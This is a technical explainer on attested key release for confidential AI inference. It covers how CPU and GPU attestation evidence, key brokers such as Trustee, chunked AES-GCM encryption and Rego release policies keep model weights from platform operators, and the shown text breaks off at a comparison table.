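# Releasing model-weight decryption keys only to attested CPU–GPU confidential deployments

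## Why encrypted weights need a check before the key is released

Attested key release lets the owner of a secret AI model run it on a machine they do not control. The owner encrypts the model's weights, the numbers that training produced and every answer depends on, and ships only the encrypted files. A separate service holds the decryption key and releases it only after the machine's processor and its graphics processors (GPUs, which do most of the arithmetic) supply signed proof that they are running in a protected state with software the owner has approved.

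Demand for confidential deployments comes from a conflict over where models should run. According to the introduction to NVIDIA's reference architecture for these deployments, leading developers protect their weights by keeping them on servers they choose and selling API access, while business customers want to process their data on machines they control. API access sends the customer's data to the developer, but giving the customer readable weights would let them copy the model.

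Encrypting the weight files is not enough by itself. Inference, the running of a trained model to produce answers, combines the user's input with the weights through long chains of multiplications that require the weights' actual values. Some methods can compute on data that stays encrypted (the best known is homomorphic encryption), but they are not mature enough for the scale and speed of AI inference, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. The server therefore needs the key to decrypt the weights before it can answer any request. On an ordinary server, the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) and anyone with administrator rights can read memory, so they can copy the key or the decrypted weights. Encrypted storage protects the weights if someone steals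 a disk, but not from the people who run the server, who are the owner's concern here.

The decryption key can't safely be stored in the program that loads the model. That program is normally not secret, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out, and anyone with a copy could extract the key. The key therefore has to be sent from outside after the program starts, and the sender has to decide whether whatever requested it should have it.

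### Who hides what from whom

Three parties take part. The model owner built or fine-tuned the model and wants to hide its weights, and often its architecture, from the other two. The data owner supplies prompts and documents, receives the answers, and wants to hide all of these from the other two. The platform operator runs the physical machines and the host software, either in a cloud or on a customer's premises. It has no secret of its own here, but it wants to be able to assure its customers that it cannot see theirs.

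NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* limits what each party can access. The operator launches the workload and keeps it running, but has no access to readable weights, model keys or decrypted memory. The design does not stop the operator from switching the machine off. The model owner defines the approved software but has no access to the customer's stored data or logs.

One company may hold two of these roles. When a business runs someone else's model in its own data centre, it is both the data owner and the platform operator, so the model owner's customer has physical possession of the hardware. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's architecture for remote checks of this kind, includes protecting a machine-learning model among its use cases and names the customer as a possible attacker. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that the owner of a model with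 dangerous capabilities may want to keep the weights out of its own reach as well, from the start of training.

### Hardware that hides memory and can prove it

The basic tool is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory the host's operating system, hypervisor and administrators cannot read. The *Confidential Computing Primer*, which the AI developer Cohere wrote for its customers, explains that TEEs protect data in use, meaning the contents of memory while a program runs, whereas ordinary encryption protects data on disk and on the network but leaves data in use open to the host.

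A confidential VM is a virtual machine run as a TEE. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The processor gives each confidential VM its own temporary key, and an encryption engine in the memory controller encrypts data written to the memory chips and decrypts data read back. The hypervisor never has that key. GPU confidential mode extends the protection to the GPU by isolating GPU memory from the host and encrypting traffic between the GPU and the confidential VM. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists this mode for the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPU generations.

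None of this helps a remote model owner who cannot tell a confidential VM from an ordinary one. An operator could start an ordinary VM, whose contents the operator can read in full, and use it to request the key. Attestation prevents this by having the hardware sign a statement of what it is and what it runs, which the owner can check remotely.

The signed statements from the processor and the GPUs are called evidence. They consist largely of measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of software, firmware or configuration. Changing a driver or the inference server changes its hash. A verifier checks the evidence against reference values, which are the approved hashes, and reports its findings as claims, which are single checked facts such as "debugging is off" or "GPU confidential mode is on". The evidence also includes a nonce, a fresh random number that prevents anyone from reusing evidence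 recorded earlier.

The model owner can believe a statement from a machine that belongs to an untrusted operator because the operator does not hold the signing key. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how this works in the confidential mode of NVIDIA's H100 GPU. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret into the chip's fuses. The GPU derives a signing key from this secret and measurements of its firmware, and a chain of certificates links that key to NVIDIA. The card's owner can request a signed report but cannot forge one. The model owner must therefore trust the chip makers instead of the operator.

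A key management system (KMS) stores keys and limits what anyone may do with them. The key broker uses the verifier's result to decide whether to release a key, following rules called the release policy. There are usually two keys: a data key that encrypts the weights and a wrapping key that encrypts the data key. The wrapped data key can be stored on the same disk as the weights because it is useless without the wrapping key, which never has to leave the KMS. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that with this arrangement, a file containing a key is no longer enough to read the weights. Reading them requires permission from the KMS, and that permission can depend on evidence.

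### One block of weights, from disk to GPU

Both the CPU and the GPUs have to prove their state because of the route the weights take. On current hardware, a single block of weights travels as follows.

1. The block starts as ciphertext on storage that the operator controls. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* allows for three places: inside the virtual machine's image, on a mounted encrypted volume, or on a file service from which the machine fetches it after booting.
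2. The confidential VM reads the block into its private memory. It is still ciphertext under the data key.
3. The serving code, the software inside the confidential VM that decrypts the weights and answers requests, applies the data key. The block is now readable for the first time, to software inside this virtual machine. In the memory chips themselves it sits scrambled under the processor's own memory key.
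4. The GPU cannot reach into the private memory to collect the block. NVIDIA's software in the confidential VM therefore encrypts it again, under a session key that it shares with the GPU, and places the result in a staging buffer, a stretch of ordinary memory that the host can read.
5. A copy engine on the GPU pulls the block across the PCIe connection between processor and GPU, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into a protected region of GPU memory.
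6. The GPU's arithmetic units read the plain values there.

By the time a block of weights reaches the GPU, it has been encrypted under three unrelated kinds of key: the data key on disk, the processor's memory key in main memory, and a session key on the way to the GPU. Only the data key concerns the model owner directly. The GPU and the driver in the confidential VM negotiate the session keys at start-up.

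Steps 4 and 5 are partly inferred. NVIDIA does not publish the source code of the software that moves weights, so Gu and colleagues intercepted its calls to an encryption library and watched which keys it fetched. They call their account of these steps reasoned speculation. They also found in the notes to a recent driver release that both Hopper and Blackwell GPUs still use staging buffers. A planned replacement would let an approved GPU read the confidential VM's private memory directly, and initial support for it reached the Linux kernel in February 2026.

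Sources differ on step 6. *C8s* (2026), a design for running clusters of confidential VMs, describes the GPU mode as encrypting GPU memory. In the more detailed account by Gu and colleagues, the weights are in GPU memory as plaintext, behind a firewall that blocks the host. Both arrangements protect the weights equally against a snooping administrator.

A large model also needs more than one GPU, so data has to travel between GPUs as well. On Hopper, the multi-GPU mode that Gu and colleagues describe encrypts PCIe traffic but leaves the direct links between GPUs unencrypted for speed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that Blackwell encrypts those links too.

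### Why neither claim is enough alone

Suppose the key broker checks only the CPU, and the GPU is in its normal mode. The evidence is genuine and the confidential VM runs the approved software, so the broker sends the key. The protection works through step 3. At step 4 there is no session key, so the block has to cross to the GPU unencrypted, through memory the host can read. The block is also exposed once it reaches GPU memory. Gu and colleagues note that in normal mode, host administrators can freely read and change GPU memory through windows that the GPU opens onto the PCIe bus.

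Gu and colleagues scanned the whole 16-megabyte window onto an H100's control registers in both normal and confidential mode. The share of reads that returned a non-zero value fell from 7.94% in normal mode to 0.02%, or 1,042 fields, in confidential mode. The firewall that blocked these reads also kept the host out of the protected region of memory. The researchers would like NVIDIA to explain what the remaining fields are for. Unless a key broker checks which mode the GPU is in, it cannot establish whether the weights are secret.

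Now suppose the broker checks only the GPU and finds a real NVIDIA chip with approved firmware, in confidential mode. The data key still goes to the virtual machine, and the weights become readable there at step 3, before the GPU has received anything. If the virtual machine is an ordinary one, the hypervisor can read the data key and the weights. It can also read the session keys, because the driver keeps its copies in the same memory.

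A good GPU report does not imply a good processor, even though NVIDIA designed the GPU mode to work only with a confidential VM. The report contains hashes of the GPU's own firmware and configuration and identifies its driver version, but it does not measure the virtual machine the GPU is connected to. Intel (2026), in the documentation for its attestation service Trust Authority, says that a GPU on its own is not a complete TEE and that attesting only the GPU is not a complete solution. Intel sells the processors, so it has an interest in saying this, but the path the weights take supports the claim.

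The model owner can directly check only the processor if the approved software itself examines the GPU and refuses to load any weights unless confidential mode is on. Checking the processor shows that this software is running, and therefore that the GPU must pass its check before the weights are loaded. *RFC 9334* allows the lead part of a multi-part device to judge the other parts and pass on the result. The GPU must still produce evidence, and the model owner now depends on the code inside the confidential VM to judge it properly.

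Present NVIDIA systems require both claims because the key and the decrypted weights pass through the confidential VM. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative in which the accelerator obtains the key and decrypts the weights, while the processor only passes along ciphertext it cannot read. In that design, only the accelerator would need attestation.

True claims about a confidential VM and a GPU can still mislead if the two are in different machines. An operator could show a sound VM in one rack and a sound GPU in another, and run the model on neither. Birkholz and colleagues therefore require that evidence be tied to the environment it describes. A draft IETF specification for Intel confidential VMs with NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud covers the case where the party relying on the result must confirm that the processor, virtual machine and GPUs are cryptographically bound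 together.

### Producing evidence, judging it, releasing a key

People often use "attestation" to mean the whole process, from the first hash to the delivery of the key. That process has three separate steps, and *RFC 9334* assigns each to a different role.

The hardware produces evidence of a machine's state but does not approve that state. A machine with debugging switched on can produce an authentic, correctly signed report of its state, even though nobody should trust it in that state.

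The verifier judges the evidence by checking signatures, looking for revoked certificates and comparing measurements with reference values. Intel's Trust Authority does this and returns a signed result. It can forward GPU evidence to a verifier that NVIDIA runs. This kind of verifier doesn't need to hold the weights or their decryption keys.

The key broker decides whether to release a particular key under its own policy. *RFC 9334* separates the verifier's policy from the policy of whoever relies on the verifier, and different people may write them. A request can therefore fail because the verifier rejects the evidence or is unreachable. It can also fail at the broker after the verifier has accepted everything, for instance because the confidential VM is sound but runs software approved for another model. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* keeps the same separation. A client inside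 the confidential VM collects evidence, a verifier checks it and a key broker acts on the result.

The first two acts can also support a third act other than releasing a key to the weights. In Cohere's service, the customer's own software checks the attestation result and then decides whether to send a prompt. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe clients who encrypt their inputs under a KMS whose policy lets only the attested environment decrypt them. This protects the prompt in the same way as the weights, except that the data owner rather than the model owner decides which attestation results are acceptable.

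## How a key travels from the broker to the confidential VM

The data key crosses a network that the platform operator can watch and alter, and arrives in a machine that the operator owns. Because approving the machine does not protect the key in transit, the broker also has to encrypt its reply so that only the approved confidential VM can read it.

Trustee, open-source software from the Confidential Containers project, delivers keys to the confidential VM using publicly documented messages. NVIDIA builds its key-release design for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, on Trustee's components. According to the project's *Architecture* page, Trustee consists of a key broker called the Key Broker Service, a verifier called the Attestation Service, and a Reference Value Provider Service that supplies the approved values. The client consists of two programs inside the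 confidential VM, one that collects evidence and one that requests keys.

### Before the first message

NVIDIA's sequence begins with the model owner, who builds and signs the VM image, encrypts the model files, writes the release policy, and loads the keys and the policy into the KMS. If the owner skipped the encryption, the operator could copy the weights from disk, and the later steps would not protect them.

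Trustee stores each key under a three-part path, much like a file name, and the owner sets a policy for releasing it. A request to change a policy must carry a token signed with the owner's private key. Without that rule, anyone who could reach the broker could install a policy that approved their own machine. By default, Trustee refuses clients that present no valid TEE evidence, as NVIDIA's *Attestation*, a guide to setting up a test copy, explains. But a confidential VM with valid evidence can run any program, including one that writes the key to an unprotected disk, so the owner also needs a policy that names the approved software.

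The operator then configures the firmware, the host software and the GPU mode, and starts the owner's image as a confidential VM. The hardware measures the image as it loads. Without these measurements, the only description of the VM would come from its own software, which could give a false description if altered. The VM holds no secrets yet, and if the operator starts the wrong image, the measurements will not match and the request for a key will fail. The operator can also pass the VM a document of configuration settings. *Crate kbs_types*, the reference for Trustee's message formats, describes this document as coming from an untrusted host, so the measurements should cover it too.

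### Request and challenge

The *KBS Attestation Protocol*, which Ding Ma, James Hunt and others developed for Trustee, has four messages.

| Message | Direction | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Request | VM to broker | Protocol version and type of TEE |
| Challenge | Broker to VM | Nonce and session identifier |
| Attestation | VM to broker | Nonce, the VM's new public key, CPU evidence, GPU evidence |
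| Response | Broker to VM | Signed attestation result, then the data key, encrypted for the VM |

The request gives the client's protocol version and the kind of TEE the client claims to be in, such as Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, but it doesn't prove that claim. It also opens a session, which the broker needs to match the evidence it later receives to the nonce it sent. NVIDIA's guide has readers request a key from a test copy of Trustee on an ordinary Linux machine, using a client that generates fake evidence, and the test succeeds if the request is refused.

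The challenge carries the nonce, which must reappear in the evidence. Without the nonce, the operator could present old evidence from when a VM was healthy, even after an attacker had broken into that VM and taken its private keys. Intel warns that the nonce may expire before the check finishes if NVIDIA's verifier responds slowly, and recommends that the client software retry.

### A public key inside the evidence

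If the evidence contained only measurements and the nonce, the operator could get the data key by writing a small program that sits between the broker and a genuine confidential VM running the approved image. The program would connect to the broker, receive the nonce and pass it to the VM. The VM would produce genuine evidence, which the program would forward to the broker. The evidence would pass every check, so the broker would send the data key to the program.

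Trustee prevents this with a temporary key pair, which the client generates inside the confidential VM when the challenge arrives. The private key stays in the VM's protected memory. The client hashes the public key together with the nonce, and the processor includes that hash in the report it signs. The broker can then encrypt its reply to the public key, and only the VM that produced the evidence can decrypt it. The operator's program can still forward every message, but it can't read the reply.

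The hash must be inside the signed report. If the public key were only sent alongside the report, the operator could replace it with their own. Intel's reports have a 64-byte field for such custom data, which is long enough for a hash but too short for an RSA public key, which runs to hundreds of bytes.

The messages need this extra encryption even though they travel over HTTPS. HTTPS lets the client confirm that it has reached the real broker, but the broker cannot determine from HTTPS whether the other end of the connection is inside the VM or in a program on the host.

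The client also needs to authenticate the broker, because an impostor could give the VM the key to a different model, and users would receive answers from that model while believing it was the approved one. The owner's weights would stay secret, because the impostor would not have their key. To authenticate the broker, the client needs the broker's public key in advance, which the protocol leaves each deployment to supply.

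### Tying the GPUs to the CPU report

A server with eight GPUs has nine devices to check, counting the processor. Trustee's client treats one device, normally the CPU, as the primary one. It collects evidence from the GPUs first, hashes it, and places the hash in the CPU's report as well. In outline, the processor signs its measurements of the VM together with this value, where H is a hash function:

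H(nonce, VM's public key, H(GPU evidence))

If someone between the VM and the broker removes one GPU's report, or replaces it with a report from a better-configured GPU in another rack, the hash no longer matches the reports. Changing the hash would require a new signature from the processor.

With the hash, the CPU's report covers only the GPU evidence that the VM's own client collected. Putting the same nonce in every report would show only that the reports were recent, because an operator could pass the nonce to any GPU in the building and get a recent report back.

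This still relies on the client to make sure that the GPU evidence came from the GPUs it will use. The signed hash fixes which evidence the client collected, and the VM's measurements show that the client was the approved software. But if that software accepted GPU reports from anywhere on the network, the signed hash could cover reports from other GPUs.

The IETF draft *Composite Platform Attestation* (September 2026) uses the same idea. One lead component signs its own measurements together with hashes of the other devices' evidence, so the verifier can use that evidence even if an untrusted program collected and delivered it.

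*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), the draft for Azure mentioned earlier, defines how a verifier should report attestation results. An optional field, set to "true", "false" or "unknown", indicates whether all the parts are provably bound to one another. The key's owner is expected to release secrets only if every part is both bound and trusted.

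The first version of that draft, from May 2026, makes two assumptions that matter for large models. The first is that the set of GPUs does not change after start-up. The result describes the GPUs only at the moment when the client collected the evidence, so the platform has to prevent anyone from adding an unchecked GPU later. The second is that GPUs do not share confidential data over direct links such as NVLink. This is a problem for models too large for one GPU, which usually depend on those links.

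### The check and the reply

Trustee's broker separates the CPU's evidence from the GPUs' and sends each part to the verifier, normally without interpreting it. The verifier checks the signatures and compares the measurements with reference values. Without the signature check, any program that printed the right hashes could obtain the key. The comparison prevents a genuine confidential VM running the operator's own software from obtaining it.

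The verifier gives each device one rating and puts the ratings in a signed token. The broker applies the release policy to that token and the path of the requested key.

After receiving the token, the VM makes a separate request for each key it needs, identifying itself with either the token or the session identifier from the challenge. The broker returns error 401 if the VM has not proved its state, and 403 if it has but the policy does not allow it the requested key.

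To send the data key, the broker generates a one-time symmetric key and encrypts the data key with it. It then encrypts the one-time key with the VM's public key and sends the VM both encrypted keys. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, if the weights have a separate wrapping key, the VM first sends the wrapped data key stored beside the weights. The KMS unwraps it and returns it encrypted with the VM's public key.

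This encryption also limits the damage if someone steals the token. The thief can present it and ask for the data key, but the broker will encrypt the reply to the public key named in the token, and the matching private key is still in the VM.

Reusing a token saves the VM from repeating the whole exchange for every key, which would slow its start-up, but later keys then depend on earlier evidence. The example tokens in the *KBS Attestation Protocol* and in the draft by Kostal and colleagues are valid for eight hours (28,800 seconds), though these are illustrations rather than recommended settings. With such a token, an attacker who took over the VM in the second hour could keep collecting keys until the token expired, if the policy allowed it.

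The serving code now decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU by the route described earlier. Red Hat (2026) specifies AES-256-GCM for this link, with keys that only the CPU and GPU TEEs can access. Without this encryption, the host could read the weights in transit. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that AI applications can run unmodified, so the serving code needs no special instructions for the link, because the changes are in NVIDIA's drivers and runtime software. In NVIDIA's sequence, the inference service starts accepting requests only after the VM has the key and has read the model.

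### Encrypting a terabyte of weights

The model owner first encrypts the weights, for example with AES-GCM, a standard method that also produces an authentication tag, a short value that reveals any change to the message. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters stored at one byte each occupy 1 TB, which exceeds AES-GCM's size limit for a single message.

The reason is a counter. AES works on blocks of 16 bytes. For each block of a message, GCM computes a 16-byte mask from the key, a starting value and a 32-bit counter, and combines the mask with the data. If the counter ran past its end, masks would repeat, and an attacker could compare two blocks that shared a mask to learn how they differ. Two of the 2³² counter values are unavailable for data, so the longest message is:

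(2³² − 2) × 16 = 68,719,476,704 bytes, or about 68.7 GB

*Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007), the US standard for AES-GCM published as NIST SP 800-38D, gives the limit on plaintext per encryption as about 64 gigabytes, where a gigabyte is 2³⁰ bytes. The code change *cipher: limit plaintext length supplied to AES-GCM* cites section 5.2.1.1 of the standard for the exact limit, 2³⁹ − 256 bits. Weights totaling 10¹² bytes are 14.55 times this limit, so the owner must split them into at least 15 separately encrypted chunks.

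Fifteen chunks is only the minimum. A loader should not use any part of a chunk until it has verified the tag, which requires processing the whole chunk. With 15 chunks, it would have to hold more than 66 GB of unverified data at a time. Splitting the model into 14,902 chunks of 64 MiB (67,108,864 bytes) lets the loader verify and pass on each one as it arrives. Storing a 12-byte starting value and a 16-byte tag with every chunk adds about 417 kB to the terabyte.

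The starting value, called the initialization vector (IV), must never repeat under the same key. According to Dworkin, a repeat can destroy almost all of the method's security. A simple approach is to use the chunk number as the IV and a new data key for each version of the model. If the owner kept the old data key for a new version, chunk 1 of both versions would have the same key and IV. Random IVs also work at this scale. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) gives a limit of 2³², or about 4.3 billion, encryptions per key with random IVs, far above the 14,902 needed here.

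Chunking also allows tampering that the tags don't detect. Each tag protects the contents of one chunk but not its place in the file. If every chunk carries its own IV, an operator could swap chunks 3 and 7, and both would still decrypt with valid tags, leaving a damaged model and no error message. The operator could also leave out the last chunk, or replace a chunk with one from an older version if the owner had reused the data key.

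The owner can prevent this with GCM's additional authenticated data, which the tag covers but which stays unencrypted. This data can include the model's name and version, the chunk's number and the total number of chunks. When the loader decrypts chunk 3, it supplies the values it expects for chunk 3, so a chunk from any other position fails. The loader uses the total to detect missing chunks. It must get the expected model version from a trusted source, such as the approved image or the broker, because an operator who could choose that value could still present a complete older model. None of these attacks reveals the weights, but a user could get answers from a model that the owner never approved.

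An encrypted disk volume avoids the size limit because disk encryption works on small sectors. Future standards may also relax the limit for whole files. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments on SP 800-38D* (2026) describes the ongoing revision of the 2007 standard and proposes a wider version of GCM that works on 32-byte blocks. There was no draft of the revised text in June 2026, so the 68.7 GB limit still applies. Even without the limit, splitting the file would still be useful for checking weights as they load.

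### Unwrapping the key inside the GPU

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative they call a single-TEE design, in which the accelerator itself obtains the key. This would remove the need for a CPU TEE.

*Enabling zero-trust GPU inference without host RAM exposure* is issue 135 in nvtrust, NVIDIA's public repository for attestation software. The user hixichen, who was testing H100 GPUs, with B200s as the target, on servers without a CPU TEE, requested two functions missing from NVIDIA's tools. The first would generate a key pair inside the GPU and put the public key in the GPU's attestation report. The second would use the private key to unwrap a data key, which would then exist in readable form only in GPU memory. This is Trustee's method with the GPU in place of the VM.

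On servers without a CPU TEE, the data key and the weights are briefly readable in ordinary memory while the model loads. hixichen notes that software can keep that memory out of crash dumps and wipe it quickly, but without any cryptographic guarantee against a privileged operator. Adding a CPU TEE would solve the problem, but hixichen says this breaks standard tools for monitoring and managing servers.

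No current NVIDIA GPU appears to support this. In a copy of issue 135, the request has no assignee, milestone or reply. That alone is weak evidence, but the vendors' own documents are consistent with it. In June 2026, Intel still described GPU confidential computing as relying on a confidential VM. In the example result published by Kostal and colleagues, who include an NVIDIA employee, the public key for delivering secrets belongs to the VM, not the GPU.

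The two proposed functions would not be enough anyway, because the host would still choose which programs the GPU runs. Once the GPU had decrypted the weights, a hostile host could send it a program that copied them out. NVIDIA's GPU report does not cover the calculations that a host later submits, so the key broker would not detect this. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore expect an accelerator of this kind to let others verify the computation it performs. The GPU would need to measure the programs it receives and refuse any that the owner had not approved. At present, the confidential VM does that job, because its approved serving code sends the programs to the GPU.

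A single-TEE design would also have to protect users' data. Serving code normally converts text into the model's numerical input on the CPU. If that CPU had no TEE, the host could read every prompt even though it could not read the weights, so the conversion would have to move to the user's device or into the GPU.

### Users' prompts and documents

Releasing the weights to an attested VM does not by itself protect the data that users send there. Many services decrypt incoming traffic at a front-end server and forward the contents. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the data owner is then sharing prompts with the service provider, even if the provider passes them straight into a TEE. To prevent the provider from reading the prompts, the user's device must encrypt them so that only the confidential VM can decrypt them, and there are two ways to arrange the keys.

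In the first, the user's software validates evidence from the VM and takes the VM's public key from it. It then encrypts the prompt with a one-time key, encrypts that key with the VM's public key, and sends both. The exchange resembles Trustee's, with the user's software in the broker's position, so the same precautions apply. The software needs its own nonce, or another way to tell that the evidence is recent. It also needs to find the public key inside the signed evidence, since otherwise the provider could substitute a key and read the prompt. The VM can encrypt its answer with the same one-time key and a different IV.

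This suits live conversations, where the user's software is already online and can refuse to send anything. Every client needs working verification code and an up-to-date list of approved measurements. A client that skips the check still gets answers, and its user may not notice.

The second arrangement is the KMS route mentioned earlier, in which the user's own policy lets only an approved VM decrypt the data. Trustee could serve as the KMS because it can hold any kind of secret as a resource, each under its own path. For example, a hospital could register the key to its patient records under one path, and the model owner could register the data key for the weights under another.

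Using a KMS works better for stored documents. The hospital can encrypt its records before any VM exists, and a replacement VM can get the key without anyone at the hospital being online. Pattern Labs and Anthropic include data that a model retrieves from storage among the inputs that need protection, and that data may stay there for months. But the hospital has to trust the KMS to apply the policy correctly, as well as whoever can change that policy.

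The model owner and the hospital each set a policy, and one VM has to satisfy both. If the model owner has approved a new version of the serving code but the hospital has not, a VM running that version will receive the weights but not the patient records.

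## Release policies that require both CPU and GPU claims

The broker applies a release policy by running a short program. In Trustee, the key's owner writes this program in Rego, the language of the open-source policy engine Open Policy Agent. Intel's Trust Authority and NVIDIA's attestation library also use Rego. In all three, a small mistake in the program can send the key to a machine with no protected GPU.

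### From evidence to a rating

Confidential Containers' *Policies* explains that Trustee divides the decision between two policies. The attestation policy runs in the verifier, where it compares the measurements with the reference values and gives each device a rating. The resource policy runs in the broker and uses those ratings and the path of the requested key to decide whether to release it.

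Separating the attestation policy from the resource policy saves work. The attestation policy depends on how a kind of VM starts up, so one policy can serve every model that runs in that kind of VM. The resource policy depends on the secret, so an owner can set a stricter rule for a valuable model without rewriting the hash comparison. The project supplies a default attestation policy for VMs that its own software starts on Intel and AMD processors, and many owners only have to add reference values. NVIDIA gives similar advice about the default policies for its GPUs.

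fitzthum (2025), in *RFC*, proposed how to extend this scheme to GPUs. The verifier keeps one attestation policy for each class of device and runs it once for every device of that class. For a VM with two GPUs, it runs the CPU policy once and the GPU policy twice. The resulting token has three entries, named cpu0, gpu0 and gpu1. fitzthum, a member of the project, chose these generic names so that a broker could easily check for a given number of valid devices.

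Each entry has one of four ratings. They come from AR4SI, an IETF draft on how to express attestation results:

- Affirming: the verifier vouches for the device.
- Warning: the verifier found a reason for concern, such as software it does not recognize.
- Contraindicated: the verifier considers the device untrustworthy.
- None: the verifier makes no judgment.

Each rating is based on up to eight scores for separate aspects of the device, including its hardware, configuration and the programs it loaded. AR4SI classes scores from 2 to 31 as affirming, 32 to 95 as warnings, and 96 to 127 as contraindicated. The device normally gets the rating of its worst score.

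An example attestation policy in Red Hat's *7.13. Trustee 값, 정책 및 시크릿 구성*, a Korean-language setup guide, starts with scores of 33 for programs, 97 for hardware and 36 for configuration, and improves a score only if the evidence meets the required conditions. Every device therefore starts as contraindicated. If the owner forgets to load the reference values, requests fail, which is much better than having them succeed without justification.

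A warning should not be enough to release the key. Suppose the operator boots an unapproved VM image on a genuine, up-to-date processor. The hardware score improves, but the score for programs stays at its starting value of 33, so the CPU's rating is a warning. A resource policy that accepted any rating except "contraindicated" would give the key to the operator's own software. According to Confidential Containers, owners should ideally release secrets only when the rating is affirming.

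Testing for an exact score can also withhold a key from a VM that should receive it. One of the project's examples releases a key only if the score for programs is exactly 2. Red Hat's policy gives a score of 3 to a VM that passes, so an owner who combined the two would never release a key.

### Which claims the ratings need to cover

An affirming rating reflects only the claims that the attestation policy examined. To protect the weights, an owner needs the two policies together to cover the following.

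| What to check | What the claim should establish | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| VM image | Every measured stage of start-up matches an approved value | The operator boots software that copies the key |
| Platform firmware | The processor's firmware is recent enough | The operator keeps a version with a known flaw |
| Debug state | Debugging is off | The host reads the VM's memory |
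| Start-up configuration | The host supplied the approved settings | The operator uses settings that open up an approved image |
| GPU model | The GPU is one the owner has approved | The model runs on a GPU with weaker protection |
| GPU firmware and driver | Measurements match, and the versions are approved | An old, flawed driver passes |
| Confidential mode | The GPU is in confidential mode | Weights cross to the GPU unencrypted |
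| Number of GPUs and switches | Every expected device is in the result | A missing device goes unnoticed |

The VM image needs more than one measurement. On Intel processors, the MRTD register holds the hash of the VM's initial contents, and four other registers can record what loads later. Intel's *Attestation Policies V2* (2024) includes an example for Azure, where a virtual security chip, or vTPM, records part of the start-up. The example checks Intel's TDX module, the VM's initial contents and the virtual firmware. It does not check the operating system, so an owner who copied it unchanged would approve any operating system running on the right firmware. Intel notes that users can add more vTPM measurements.

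A release policy needs to check the debug state separately from the image hashes. According to Kostal and colleagues, Intel's debug mode gives the host's hypervisor access to the VM's processor state and private memory. The operator can therefore read the weights even when all the image hashes are correct.

The start-up configuration can undo the protection of an approved image. In Confidential Containers, a program inside the VM called the Kata Agent carries out commands from the host, such as starting a container. A separate agent policy lists the commands it may accept, and the host supplies that policy when it starts the VM. An operator could start the approved image with an agent policy that permits opening a shell, then use the shell to look inside the VM. The processor records a hash of the supplied settings, in a field called HostData on AMD and in MRCONFIGID or a related field on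 Intel. The resource policy can require this hash to match the approved one before the key is released.

The GPU's software needs a version check as well as a measurement check. NVIDIA publishes signed lists of correct measurements for each version of its driver and firmware, and the verifier uses the list for the version that the GPU reports. A two-year-old driver should therefore match its own list. Unless NVIDIA has revoked the certificates behind that list, only a minimum version or a list of allowed versions will block it.

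The sample GPU result in NVIDIA's *Configuring attestation* has no claim for confidential mode, although it has claims for secure boot, driver and firmware versions, the nonce and the match of measurements. An owner who relies on those claims should check that key release fails for a GPU in normal mode. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, a form for recording a deployment's settings and tests, includes this case among the tests in which key release must fail.

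NVSwitches, the chips that route data between the GPUs in larger servers, have their own firmware and produce their own evidence. NVIDIA's sample list includes their claims alongside the GPU claims, so a policy can count and check them in the same way.

### Trustee's default policy and published examples

Trustee's documented default resource policy checks almost none of this. It releases a key to any client unless its evidence comes from the sample attester, the test program that generates fake evidence. Confidential Containers acknowledges that this establishes only that some TEE made the request and guarantees nothing about the TEE's state. A real confidential VM with obsolete firmware and the operator's own software would pass.

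Recent releases appear to keep this default. NVIDIA's guide uses Trustee 0.21.0 for the fake-evidence test mentioned earlier and attributes the refusal to the default policy. This is consistent with the documentation, but it does not show how the default treats a real TEE in a bad state. NVIDIA also warns that the setup file for version 0.21.0 downloads whichever program images are newest. An owner who tests a policy should therefore fix the exact images as well as the release number, or production may run different code.

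The project's examples are stricter than the default, but they check only cpu0's rating and never mention gpu0. One example requires an affirming CPU rating. Others also require an AMD CPU, or accept AMD for one set of keys and Intel for another. A contraindicated GPU rating in the token therefore has no effect on the decision.

Most of the examples name the rule that grants access "allow", but those that distinguish between key paths name it "allowed". The default policy file in Trustee 0.10.1 used "allow", so that is the safer choice. If the broker checks "allow", a policy that defines only "allowed" should release nothing, which is inconvenient but safe. But if an owner pastes an "allowed" rule into a file that already sets "allow" to true by default, the new rule would have no effect and the broker would release every key.

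One example has a similar problem with paths. The project describes it as limiting requests to certain repositories, but the code tests the second part of the path. NVIDIA's guide gives the order as repository, type and tag, so the second part is the type. If two model owners shared a broker and kept their keys in separate repositories, this rule would not separate access to those keys.

### A rule that counts the GPUs

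The following resource policy is for a server with eight GPUs. It releases one key, under a made-up path, and uses the entry names from fitzthum's proposal.

```
package policy
import rego.v1

default allow := false

allow if {
    data.plugin == "resource"
    data["resource-path"] == ["acme", "weights", "model-7"]
    input.submods.cpu0["ear.status"] == "affirming"
    gpus := [g | some name, g in input.submods; startswith(name, "gpu")]
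    count(gpus) == 8
    every g in gpus { g["ear.status"] == "affirming" }
}
```

Every line in the last block must hold. The first two limit the rule to one key, and the third requires an affirming CPU. The policy then collects every entry whose name begins with "gpu" and checks that there are exactly eight and that all are affirming. Because the count must be exact, the rule also fails if there is an unplanned ninth GPU. An owner would still need to add the hash of the start-up configuration if the attestation policy does not cover it.

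The table compares this rule with three weaker ones. Each of the first three cases has only the fault named in its column heading. The unapproved image results in a warning for the CPU, as in the earlier example.

| Policy | No GPU reported | One of eight GPUs has a warning | Unapproved VM image | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
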